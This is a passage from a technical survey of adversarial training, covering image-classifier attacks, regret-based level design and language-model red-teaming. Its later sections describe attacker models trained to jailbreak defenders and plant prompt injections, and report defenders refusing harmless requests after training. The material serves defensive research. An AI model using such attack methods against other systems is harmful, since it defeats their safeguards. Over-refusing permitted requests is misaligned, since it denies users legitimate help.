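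Here δᵢ is the change to example i, whose label yᵢ stays the same. The budget ε limits the change to any single pixel value, and is unrelated to the accuracy ε in the convergence theorems. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255, so each colour value can change by up to 8 on its scale of 0 to 255.

### The perturbations as a choice of distribution

An adversary that alters each input also picks a distribution, because every set of perturbations yields a new data set. The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far examples must move to turn one data set into another, and its order-∞ version counts only the example that moves furthest. The adversary's uncertainty set is a ball of radius ε in this version, so every example can move by up to ε, which is the budget in adversarial training. In *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, Stefansson, Vävinggren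 and Ribeiro (2026) recall that adversarial training is equivalent, under mild conditions, to training against the worst distribution in this ball, and then ask what changes at lower orders.

For linear regression with squared error, it can be proved that a ball of order *p* (2 or more) gives each example its own budget tᵢ, subject only to a limit on the average of tᵢᵖ. Suppose two examples have prediction errors of 3 and 1, ε is 1, and the model's coefficients are scaled so that one unit of budget adds one unit of prediction error. At order ∞ both examples get a budget of 1, and the mean squared error rises from 5 to 10. At order 2 the badly fitted example gets 1.34 and the other gets 0.45, and the mean squared error rises to 10.47. Adversarial training corresponds to order ∞, the only case in which the adversary cannot move budget between examples.

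A penalty can also replace a limit on total movement, as in Cheng and colleagues' transport-map method. *Learning while Respecting Privacy and Robustness to Distributional Uncertainties and Adversarial Data* (Sadeghi, Wang and colleagues, 2020) penalises the adversary for each unit of movement and adjusts the penalty along with θ. A high enough penalty again makes every example's inner problem strongly concave, so Danskin's theorem applies. A hard budget per pixel does not guarantee strong concavity.

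### A nested loop that starts afresh

Mądry and colleagues search for each perturbation with a multi-step attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

```
MULTI-STEP ADVERSARIAL TRAINING
repeat:
    pick a batch of images x with labels y
    δ = random values between −ε and ε       # earlier perturbations are gone
    K times:
        δ = δ + s·sign(∇x ℓ(θ; x + δ, y))
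        clip δ to lie between −ε and ε
    θ = θ − a·∇θ ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)
```

The sign function moves every pixel by the full step *s* in whichever direction raises the loss. The CIFAR-10 experiments used seven steps of 2/255.

This is the nested schedule with the inner loop cut short. Unlike a group weight or an adversary network, δ is discarded after each learner step. Storing it would help less than expected, because with 50,000 images and batches of 128, an image recurs only after about 390 steps, often shifted or mirrored. The game θφ circles because the adversary's position carries over between steps, so circling cannot arise here in the same way. The main risk is that K steps fail to find an input with high enough loss.

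For trained networks, the search for the worst perturbation seems easier than the theory suggests. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attack found many different perturbations with nearly the same loss.

The inner loop makes training several times slower. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) reported that a CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes to train ordinarily and 5,418 minutes with seven-step adversarial training.

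### One step, and "free" steps

The cheapest attack takes a single step of size ε from the original image:

$$\delta = \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x, y)\big)$$

This is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, FGSM would find the worst input, because a linear loss is largest when every pixel moves as far as it can in the direction that increases the loss. Training then takes two gradient evaluations per learner step.

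Shafahi and colleagues also remove the second evaluation. Their "free" method updates θ and δ simultaneously, using gradients from a single backward pass. It trains on each batch *m* times in a row so that δ can build up over several steps, and divides the number of passes through the data by *m* to keep the total computation constant. With *m* = 8, the network reached 46.3% accuracy under a 20-step attack with ten restarts after 785 minutes of training, compared with 45.5% for the seven-step method.

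Free training also passes δ on to the next batch, which contains different images. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, saw little reason why a perturbation made for one picture should suit another, and guessed that any non-zero start would do. They tested this with one-step training on CIFAR-10. *Multi-step accuracy* below means accuracy on test images altered by a strong multi-step attack:

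| Training attack | Accuracy on clean images | Multi-step accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from zero | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

For small networks that classify handwritten digits, a solver can check every allowed perturbation. It proved almost the same accuracy for one-step and 40-step training, 96.8% and 96.7% respectively. The two models that scored zero still appear to work well on clean images.

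### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues found that the failed runs had been working until they collapsed within a couple of passes through the data (*epochs*). They named the event *catastrophic overfitting*. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such run, in which the collapse came around epoch 23 of 30:

| Measured on test images | Before | After |
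|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the one-step attack | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under the multi-step attack | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

*Gradient alignment* is the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It equals 1 when the loss is linear there, and is near 0 when the two gradients are unrelated. Until the collapse, the one-step attack was nearly as effective as the multi-step attack, which produced an average loss at most 5% higher.

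Training against a one-step attack can fail, as an image with a single pixel shows. Suppose the attack can move the pixel by up to 1, and the loss rises from 0.1 at the start to 2.1 at a move of 0.5, then falls back to 0.1 at a move of 1. The one-step attack follows the uphill slope at the start, moves the full distance and lands where the loss is 0.1. An attack with two steps of 0.5 reaches the peak after its first step and stops there. The learner trains only on inputs from the one-step attack, so its gradient does nothing to lower the peak. Wong and colleagues found a matching pattern in a collapsed network. The multi-step attack's changes tended to fall between zero and the limit on their size, whereas on a healthy network they lay near the limit.

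Wong and colleagues blamed a lack of variety in the perturbations, because a one-step attack from zero changes each pixel by the full budget or not at all. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ruled this out by restricting the ten-step attack to the same changes. Accuracy under a multi-step attack was 50.6% with the restriction and 50.5% without it. The attack needs to find a corner of the allowed region where the loss is high.

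The collapse can also happen in a shallow network. It occurred in a network with one layer of four filters, where one filter became an edge detector that amplified tiny noise. Deleting that filter raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Alignment is high at random initial weights, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that it is at least 0.5 for wide one-layer networks. This explains why one-step training starts well.

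### What the learner gains by collapsing

The one-step attack uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the pattern it adds can reveal the label. A model can then classify the image from the pattern alone. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) develops this explanation and treats the collapse as the same kind of event as a *backdoor*, where a model learns to respond to a planted trigger. Robey, Pappas and colleagues report supporting evidence in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023). At the end of one-step training, their network correctly classified 75.4% of clean images and 94.2% of images altered by the one-step attack, so the attack must have been supplying information.

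Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, instead attributes the collapse to weights drifting in directions that barely change the training loss, so training doesn't pull them back. Pan trained a model against one-step attacks, saving the weights every 100 batches and keeping a running average of them. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy against multi-step attacks fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but multi-step accuracy dropped by about three quarters.

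The two accounts differ on whether the collapse lowers the training loss. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network, the loss under the one-step attack fell. Pan's flat path may partly reflect the training recipe, which includes label smoothing of 0.4. With ten classes, this sets the target probability for the correct class at about 0.64 instead of 1, so the loss cannot drop below about 1.44, and large changes in accuracy have little effect on it. Repeating the straight-line test without label smoothing would help show whether the collapse is a drift or a shortcut that lowers the training loss.

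### Remedies

A random start helps because clipping the step back into the budget makes the perturbation shorter on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. Wong and colleagues had proposed a different reason. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, the typical change per pixel is about 7/255, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried a plain step of 7/255 with no random start. Training this way, stopped before any collapse, reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% with the random start. On CIFAR-10 the random start only raises the budget at which training fails, from just above 6/255 to 10/255.

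Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds one minus the gradient alignment to the learner's loss, which penalises the learner for bending the loss surface. It makes one-step training about three times slower. Multi-step accuracy on CIFAR-10, without early stopping, was as follows:

| Training method | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| One step from zero | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| One step from a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
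| Free training, *m* = 8 | 45.90% | 0.00% |
| Two steps | 48.43% | 9.92 ± 14.00% |
| One step with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two steps with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| Ten steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

The second column is the most relevant to the theory of short inner loops. Two steps are enough at one budget but usually fail at double that budget, so no fixed K is safe in general. The failure here comes from taking too few steps, unlike in the previous section, where a reweighting network did harm by taking too many. The threshold also varies with the data. On ImageNet, plain one-step training did not collapse at budgets up to 6/255, while the version with a random start did at 6/255.

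As a safeguard that takes little compute, Wong and colleagues suggest running a five-step attack on one training batch after each epoch and stopping training when accuracy under that attack drops sharply. With this check, the zero-start run keeps 38.9% accuracy under attack, but it ends early and reaches only 71.1% clean accuracy.

Later methods mostly change the attack. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a one-step attack that uses second-order information, groups these methods by strategy. Some add larger random noise, and others adapt the step size. One 2025 method sets the step for each image by how closely its random noise aligns with the gradient. A third group starts from perturbations saved earlier in training, which restores some of the memory that the standard scheme discards.

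Pan instead lets the collapse happen and then reverses it. After every epoch, the method measures multi-step accuracy on held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far, the method replaces the weights with their running average. This average has a decay rate of 0.9995 per batch, so 100 batches of collapsed weights make up only about 5% of it. The learner's loss also contains two terms that keep its outputs on clean and altered images close together, which requires a third forward pass.

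The next table compares accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. For each run, it uses the checkpoint that scored best on held-out data, which is why plain one-step training scores well above zero.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain one-step | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| LIET (2025), the best earlier fast method | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
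| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| Multi-step | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| Multi-step, weights averaged | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

One-step training has thus caught up with averaged multi-step training using about half the computation. The reset explains only part of this result. It fired in one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and never on the other two data sets, although two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without it. Its timing is also critical. On one seed, raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed the reset by an epoch, and final accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%. Resetting cannot rescue plain one-step training, because the average eventually drifts there too. By Pan's calculation, four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

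### Robust overfitting is a different problem

Robustness also declines in multi-step training, but more slowly and for a different reason. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues. The error on attacked test images reached a low of 43.2% just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked *training* images kept falling. They named this *robust overfitting*.

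| Data set | Budget | Lowest error under attack | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Running a strong attack on the training images easily distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. After catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under this attack is zero because the inner search has failed. In robust overfitting, the model withstands the attack on its training images but does worse on new ones, so the min-max optimisation is making progress and the problem is the gap between training and test performance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the remedies also differ. GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting for as long as 200 epochs, but training beyond 30 epochs still slightly lowered accuracy on test images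 under a multi-step attack.

Smoother learning-rate schedules did not remove robust overfitting, and neither standard regularisation nor data augmentation beat early stopping, which keeps the best checkpoint. Much of the field's apparent progress also disappeared when plain multi-step training used early stopping. It then matched TRADES, a leading 2019 method, with 43.2% error against 43.4%.

A large network need not overfit in this way. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that, if the classes are well separated and the budget suits the data, infinitely many large networks have almost no adversarial training error and also do well on new attacked data. The proof constructs such networks but does not show that gradient descent finds them. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025)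 offers a link between the two kinds of overfitting, since in both the network stops using features that several classes share, gradually in one case and almost completely in the other.

### Should the attacker use a different loss?

Robey and colleagues trace robust overfitting to the objective itself. The aim is to reduce the number of errors, but that number changes in jumps, so training uses the cross-entropy loss instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. This works for the learner because cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it pushes the error down. But the attacker tries to increase the error, and raising an upper bound need not do that.

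Their example, with numbers filled in, has ten classes. One perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the rest 0.10 each. The model still classifies the input correctly, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. A second perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so the model is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first perturbation and misses the error.

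Their attacker instead maximises the *margin*, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one, which is positive exactly when that wrong class beats the correct one. It runs a separate attack for each wrong class and keeps the one with the largest margin. The learner still minimises cross-entropy on the altered inputs, so the two players no longer share one objective and the game is not zero-sum. The attack is about as strong as AutoAttack, coming within 0.17 points of it on nine leading models with 30 steps and one start.

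The paper's claim that the standard objective voids all guarantees is too strong. The largest cross-entropy within the budget is still an upper bound on the worst-case error. If it is below 0.69 for an image, the correct class has a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so no attack can succeed. The margin attacker gives a tighter bound, and the learner spends no effort on perturbations that were not causing errors. Both guarantees assume that the attacker solves its problem exactly, which a few gradient steps do not ensure.

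The CIFAR-10 results give accuracy under attack at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. The second attack, APGD, is a version of PGD that adapts its own step size:

| Training method | Ten-step PGD, best → last | APGD, best → last |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy attacker, 10 steps | 46.7% → 39.9% | 44.4% → 42.6% |
| Margin attacker, 10 steps | 45.7% → 45.4% | 44.3% → 44.1% |
| Margin attacker, 20 steps | 50.0% → 48.7% | 45.3% → 45.3% |

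At the same number of steps, the two methods' best checkpoints are about equally good, so the new objective does not make the learner more robust than early stopping does. It does nearly remove the decline afterwards, though the size of that benefit depends on the test. The margin attacker's final model leads by 5.5 points under PGD but by only 1.5 under APGD. With ten classes, the margin attacker also needs about nine times as many gradient evaluations as the cross-entropy attacker, and the comparison does not separate the effect of this extra search from that of the new loss. A cross-entropy attacker with nine random starts per image would be a fairer baseline.

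## What happens when the adversary writes new tasks or prompts?

A limit on how much each pixel can change keeps an altered photograph close to the original, so its label usually still fits. An adversary that builds mazes or writes prompts has no original to stay close to. If it is rewarded only for raising the learner's loss, it can build a maze with no route to the goal, or write a prompt that makes a language model reply with gibberish. Training on these tasks teaches the learner little about navigation or real attacks. Methods for such adversaries therefore reward the adversary only for tasks on which a better learner would have done better.

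### Rewarding the adversary for regret

Dennis and colleagues tested purely adversarial training in two simulations. In one, the adversary builds a grid maze by placing the learner, then the goal, then the wall blocks one at a time, and it earns the negative of the learner's reward. The learner trained this way could solve mazes only about as long as those solved by a learner trained on random layouts. Using a population of such adversaries did no better. In the other simulation, the learner controls a hopping robot and the adversary pushes on its joints. The researchers initially capped the adversary's force at 10% of the learner's strength and raised the cap to 100% over 300 iterations. Once the cap reached 100%, the learner's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

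Their alternative, PAIRED, is the method that rewards the adversary for regret, measured against a second agent. Each round runs as follows:

```
PAIRED
repeat:
    the adversary builds a level
    the learner plays it several times       → average score A
    the second agent plays it several times  → best score B
    regret = B − A
    update the learner to lower the regret
    update the second agent and the adversary to raise it
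```

All three updates use scores from before any of the players moved, so these are simultaneous steps.

A small bonus for speed turns this reward into a curriculum. Suppose an agent receives 1 minus 0.005 per move for solving a maze and 0 for failing. The learner fails both a 20-move maze and a 60-move maze, while the second agent solves both by the shortest route. The regret is 0.9 on the short maze and 0.7 on the long one, so the adversary gains most from the easiest maze that the learner cannot yet solve. Once the learner masters the short maze, the regret there drops to zero and the adversary gains more from the long one.

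Minimising the worst-case regret can guarantee success on every solvable level. Suppose some policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, succeeds on all of them. Its regret is at most the spread between the best and worst successful scores on solvable levels, and at most the spread between the best and worst failing scores on unsolvable ones. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least the gap between the worst success and the best failure. If that gap is larger than both spreads, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret must succeed on every solvable level. The speed bonus makes this condition harder to meet: in the example, every maze must take fewer than about 100 moves, because a slower success would score closer to a failure than to the fastest success.

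PAIRED provably finds the minimax-regret policy if training ends at a Nash equilibrium where the adversary and the second agent jointly play their best reply to the learner. Without that coordination, an equilibrium guarantees only that the learner does at least as well as the second agent on every level. Dennis and colleagues do not prove that training reaches an equilibrium. The accuracy of the regret estimate also depends on the second agent's skill. When neither agent can solve a level yet, the estimate is zero, as it is for an impossible level, so the adversary has no incentive to build the unsolved level.

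The tests used mazes that a person had designed and that no agent had seen in training, with ten trials for each of five training runs:

| Test maze | PAIRED | Pure opposition | Random layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The differences were much smaller on easy layouts. On the harder maze, the best method succeeded in only nine of 50 trials, but the other two never succeeded. In the hopping task, PAIRED kept the adversary's pushes manageable without capping them, and its learner performed better when mass and friction changed.

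### From a level builder to a list of levels

PAIRED trains three networks against one another, which *PACE* (2026) describes as often unstable and computationally demanding. Later methods simplify the adversary. *SPADE* (2026) reports that Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) replaces the level builder with a store of past levels and replays those with high regret, and that ACCEL makes random changes to such levels to produce harder ones.

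Computing exact regret requires the best possible policy for each level, which is usually unknown, so these methods use substitutes. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses *learnability*, which suits tasks that end in success or failure. A level that the learner solves with probability *p* has learnability *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5, 0.09 at *p* = 0.9, and zero if the level is impossible or already mastered. Learnability therefore filters out unsolvable levels without a second agent.

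PAIRED's estimate can equal learnability. Suppose that the learner and the second agent each solve a level with probability *p*, score 1 for success and 0 for failure, and get two attempts each. On average, the better of the second agent's two scores is 2*p* − *p*², and the learner's mean score is *p*. The difference is *p* − *p*², which is the learnability. So even when the two agents are equally good, PAIRED's adversary gains from levels that they solve about half the time.

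### A convergence theorem for choosing levels

Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, explain why PAIRED has no convergence proof. Its adversary is a neural network, so the objective is not concave in the adversary's parameters, and its equilibrium argument treats the learner as picking from a finite list of fixed policies instead of adjusting weights. Their method, NCC, replaces the network with a list of probabilities φ₁, …, φ_N, one for each level in a buffer of N levels:

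$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ \sum_{i=1}^N \phi_i\, s_i(\theta) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{i=1}^N \phi_i \log \phi_i$$

Here sᵢ(θ) is the learner's regret on level *i*. This is group reweighting with levels in place of groups, plus a penalty that pushes the weights towards equality and makes the objective strongly concave in φ. At α = 0.05, the value used for mazes, if one level's regret is 0.1 higher than another's, the adversary's best response gives it 7.4 times the weight.

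In each round, the algorithm samples training levels according to the probabilities φ and scores the learner on all N levels. It then updates the learner and φ simultaneously, taking a small gradient step for the learner and a much larger one for φ, and moves φ to the nearest valid list of probabilities.

The proof applies the two-timescale theorem of Lin and colleagues, which requires a limit ℓ on how fast the gradients change. Monette and colleagues obtain one by imposing several restrictions:

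- The buffer is finite and never changes.
- Episodes have a maximum length, and rewards have a maximum size.
- The learner's network is smooth, and it gives every action some minimum probability.
- Every level keeps a probability of at least ξ.

The last restriction keeps the curvature of the penalty, α/φᵢ, bounded.

With learning rates of order α²/ℓ³ for the learner and 1/ℓ for the adversary, the best iterate of the run is an ε-stationary policy. If Δ is the initial gap between the worst-case loss and its minimum, substituting into the theorem of Lin and colleagues gives a number of rounds of order

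$$\frac{\ell^3}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{\Delta}{\alpha^2} + \frac{2}{\alpha}\right)$$

The paper prints the second term with ε⁴ in place of ε², apparently by mistake. The number of episodes per level in each round must also grow like 1/ε².

Because of the floor ξ on the probabilities, this theorem requires a very large timescale ratio. With N levels, ξ cannot exceed 1/N, so ℓ is at least αN and the condition number κ = ℓ/α is at least N. The prescribed ratio is of order κ², which is at least 16 million, ignoring constants, for the 4,000-level buffers in the experiments. Most of the experiments used a ratio of 100.

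The theorem also covers pure opposition, where sᵢ is the negative of the learner's reward. For a fixed buffer, the learner's gradient is the same as with regret, because the best possible score on a level is a constant. Only the weights differ, and under pure opposition they favour unsolvable levels. A run can therefore converge as the theorem guarantees, but on levels that are useless for training. A stationary policy also need not solve every solvable level. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still guarantees this only if both players reach a Nash equilibrium.

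Even when regret is computed exactly, the adversary can put weight on a level where the learner can no longer improve. For example, a learner that sees only the squares around it cannot match a policy made for one particular maze. If its score in that maze is at most 0.7 and the best possible score is 1, its regret never falls below 0.3. The adversary then keeps weight on the maze, just as group DRO keeps weight on a group with many wrong labels.

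The practical version of NCC differs from the version covered by the theorem. It uses more elaborate learning algorithms and usually replaces low-scoring levels with new random ones during training. On two of the three benchmarks, it performs best with a form of learnability, which the proof doesn't cover because it is not the negative of the learner's reward.

| Benchmark | Best score for the adversary | Penalty weight α | Buffer | Result |
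|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid (mazes) | Regret | 0.05 | Refreshed | Best average solve rate, with a large lead on the hardest solvable mazes |
| XLand-Minigrid (grid puzzles) | Learnability | 0 | Refreshed | Much higher solve rate than earlier methods |
| Craftax (survival game) | Generalised learnability | 0.05, then falling | Fixed | Better than PLR, but similar to plain sampling by the same score |

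The biggest gain in average performance came on XLand-Minigrid, where the conditions of the theorem fail most clearly because setting α to zero removes the strong concavity the proof depends on. On Craftax, methods that use the same score did about equally well whether or not they trained the level weights by gradient steps, so the choice of score probably mattered more than the optimisation. The best support for the min-max objective comes from Minigrid, the only benchmark where true regret is available. Monette and colleagues tested each method there on the solvable mazes it found hardest, and NCC with regret clearly beat all the others.

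### One language model in both roles

Attacks on language models follow the same pattern. The learner is a *defender* that should answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. The adversary is an *attacker* that rewrites requests to make the defender do the opposite. Gradients cannot pass through the text the models exchange, so both use reinforcement learning, with scores from a third model, the *judge*, as rewards.

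Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, uses a single model as both attacker and defender, with instructions that tell it which role to play. In each round, the attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender sees only the rewritten prompt. A judge then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender is rewarded when its reply is harmless, and also when it refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one. The attacker receives the negative of these rewards. The harmless requests prevent the defender from winning by refusing everything.

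A frozen copy of the model generates each batch, and then a combined update for both roles changes the shared weights. The two players again step simultaneously, but here every improvement to one also changes the other's parameters. The researchers found it critical to rescale the two roles' reward signals separately, so that one model could learn from opposite rewards.

The method's equilibrium theorem has a short proof. The defender earns −1 for an unsafe reply and at least 0 for a safe one, including a refusal. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt still drew an unsafe reply. If the attacker always sent this prompt, the defender would earn −1, so the defender's equilibrium reward can be no higher than that. But the defender could then raise its reward to at least 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

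The theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the judge accepts the reply. The proof treats the defender's reply to each prompt as fixed, but a language model samples its replies. Suppose a prompt gets an unsafe reply, with reward -1, 1% of the time and a safe reply, with reward 0.5, otherwise. The defender's average reward on it is 0.485, which is not negative, so the proof's contradiction does not arise. Such a prompt can remain at equilibrium as long as the attacker has a better one to send.

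### Attackers that settle on one trick

One attacker in the experiments trained alone against a frozen defender. Although it started from varied requests, it ended up using a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. Its effective number of tactics was 1.9, compared with 4.6 for the self-play attacker, which used no tactic more than 30% of the time. The attacker trained alone also drifted from its instructions, and only about 60% of its rewritten prompts kept the harmful or harmless intent of the original.

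The closed-form best reply under a KL penalty shows why a fixed opponent encourages this. With the penalty weight of 0.01 used in these experiments, if one attack's average reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of about 22,000. The penalty is too weak to preserve variety if the defender is fixed. A defender that adapts lowers the reward of whatever attack has become common, which pushes the attacker toward other attacks.

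The next table shows the effect on a defender with 14 billion parameters. Attack success is the share of disguised harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak collection that got a harmful reply. The win rate compares the quality of the defender's ordinary answers with that of GPT-4o's. Defender-only training uses a fixed set of attacks.

| Training | Attack success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 36.9% |
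| Defender only | 51.4% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, plus ordinary examples | 50.5% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary examples | 37.2% | 38.1% |

The defender trained on fixed attacks soon handled them almost perfectly, but it did much worse than the self-play defender on new ones. Adversarial training alone, with or without a live attacker, also made the defender worse at ordinary conversation. Mixing in supervised examples fixed this but removed a good part of the safety gain from self-play.

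### Swapping rewards instead of negating them

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues that this game should not be zero-sum. Its method, AdvGame, asks the judge how well the defender deflects a harmful request, meaning that it offers safe information on a related subject, or how well it answers a harmless one. If the attacker earned the negative of that score, gibberish would be as good for it as a harmful answer. AdvGame therefore gives the attacker the defender's goal for the opposite kind of request. On a harmful request the attacker wins if the defender complies, and on a harmless one it wins if the defender deflects. The difference is easy to see if we give each kind of reply to a harmful request a simple score:

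| Defender's reply to a harmful request | Defender's score | Attacker's score if negated | Attacker's score if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With swapped rewards, the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. This resembles the margin attack on image classifiers, where the adversary's loss also differs from the learner's. The attacker also gets no reward if a check finds that its rewritten prompt changes the meaning of the original request.

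The argument is weaker against Self-RedTeam's own rewards than against plain negation. A judge would presumably label gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal. On a harmful prompt, the attacker would then get the refusal reward but not the larger reward for a harmful reply, and on a harmless prompt it would get neither. In both cases, a real failure would give it more reward.

AdvGame also uses separate models for the attacker and defender, on the grounds that a model that writes harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe as a defender. Its judge picks the better of two replies, because language models do this more reliably than they assign scores. Both models update after every batch. The attacker's prompts are ranked using the better of the defender's two replies to each prompt, so the attacker trains against a slightly improved defender and gets some of the lookahead of an alternating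 step.

AdvGame shows that its equilibrium is unique when both players have a KL penalty. If the defender could choose its reply to every prompt independently, its best reply to each prompt would not depend on how often the attacker sent it. The attacker would then face a fixed opponent, and the two players could not cycle. This holds only if the defender knows whether the original request was harmful, but a real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If the same prompt could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the defender's best reply depends on which kind the attacker more often rewrites into that prompt. A neural network also uses the same weights for every prompt, so it cannot choose each reply independently, and its best replies again depend on how often the attacker sends each prompt.

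### Phases, averages and frozen attackers

AdvGame rejects phased alternation as inefficient and potentially unstable, but does not test it with its own losses and models. The closest comparison is with LifelongSA, which trains attacker and defender in turn for two rounds and restarts the defender from scratch each time. On the same WildJailbreak test, LifelongSA's defender gave harmful replies to 0.1% of the attacks, compared with 6.4% for AdvGame's. But it complied with only 11.2% of harmless requests written to resemble attacks, compared with 69.9% for AdvGame's. The two defenders started from slightly different base models and learned from different kinds of reward, so the comparison cannot show whether the phases made LifelongSA's defender so much more cautious.

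The tests of AdvGame's own components are more informative. The researchers changed one part at a time and trained a defender with 7 billion parameters. The figures are attack success rates on WildJailbreak and on HarmBench, another collection of attacks:

| Version | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 69.6% | 31.6% |
| Full method | 8.5% | 4.7% |
| Attacker frozen | 16.6% | 5.1% |
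| Judge scores each reply separately | 30.8% | 14.1% |
| No averaged copies | 49.5% | 19.9% |

The *averaged copies* had the largest effect. The full method generates training prompts and replies from running averages of both players' weights instead of the current weights. AdvGame's explanation is that data from the current models make each player overfit to the other's latest change. An averaged attacker changes more slowly, so the defender has a steadier target. Averaging is a common remedy in other min-max problems too. The full method also returns the averaged models at the end, so some of the gain may come from averaging the final weights rather than from steadier training. The reported decay rate of 0.95 would normally mean an average over about 20 steps, but the printed formula gives the newest weights a 95% share, which would be hardly any averaging.

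Freezing the attacker mattered less. The frozen attacker learned only to write in the required format, yet the defender trained against it did nearly as well as the full method on HarmBench and half as well on WildJailbreak. Most of the improvement over the original model therefore did not require an adaptive attacker. The table has no error bars, so small differences in it are unreliable.

The KL penalty keeps the attacker's prompts close to readable text, and the defender resists readable attacks best. The success rate of PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites readable prompts, fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. The success rate of GCG, an attack that builds unreadable strings, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%, slightly worse than Self-RedTeam's 23.4%. A weak attacker can also leave the defender too cautious. AdvGame training reduced a Llama model's compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking requests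 from 98.8% to 69.9%, but reduced a Qwen model's only from 100% to 94.4%. The researchers attribute the Llama model's drop to its attacker, which produced too few harmless prompts of this kind.

### Training against many defenders

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger attacker, trained at OpenAI with about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. The attacker mostly looks for *prompt injections*, hostile instructions hidden in material that the defender reads while doing a task. It may change only a designated part of that material, and it earns nothing for an attack that breaks the rules. The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it cannot win by doing nothing.

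The attacker can try out drafts on the defender before submitting one. This is an inner loop of search against a fixed opponent, like the multi-step attack on images, except that the attacker searches within a single attempt. Both models' weights still change only once per round.

Wallace and colleagues tracked the attacker's success rate in smaller, controlled runs. The rate fell repeatedly as the defender learned to resist one kind of attack, then recovered when the attacker found another. Simple attacks appeared early in training and more complex ones later. These dips could also occur if the players were forgetting and relearning the same few tricks in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. To check, the researchers tested attackers and defenders saved at different points in the run against each other. Later attackers did better against almost every defender, including the early ones, which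 would not happen in a pure cycle.

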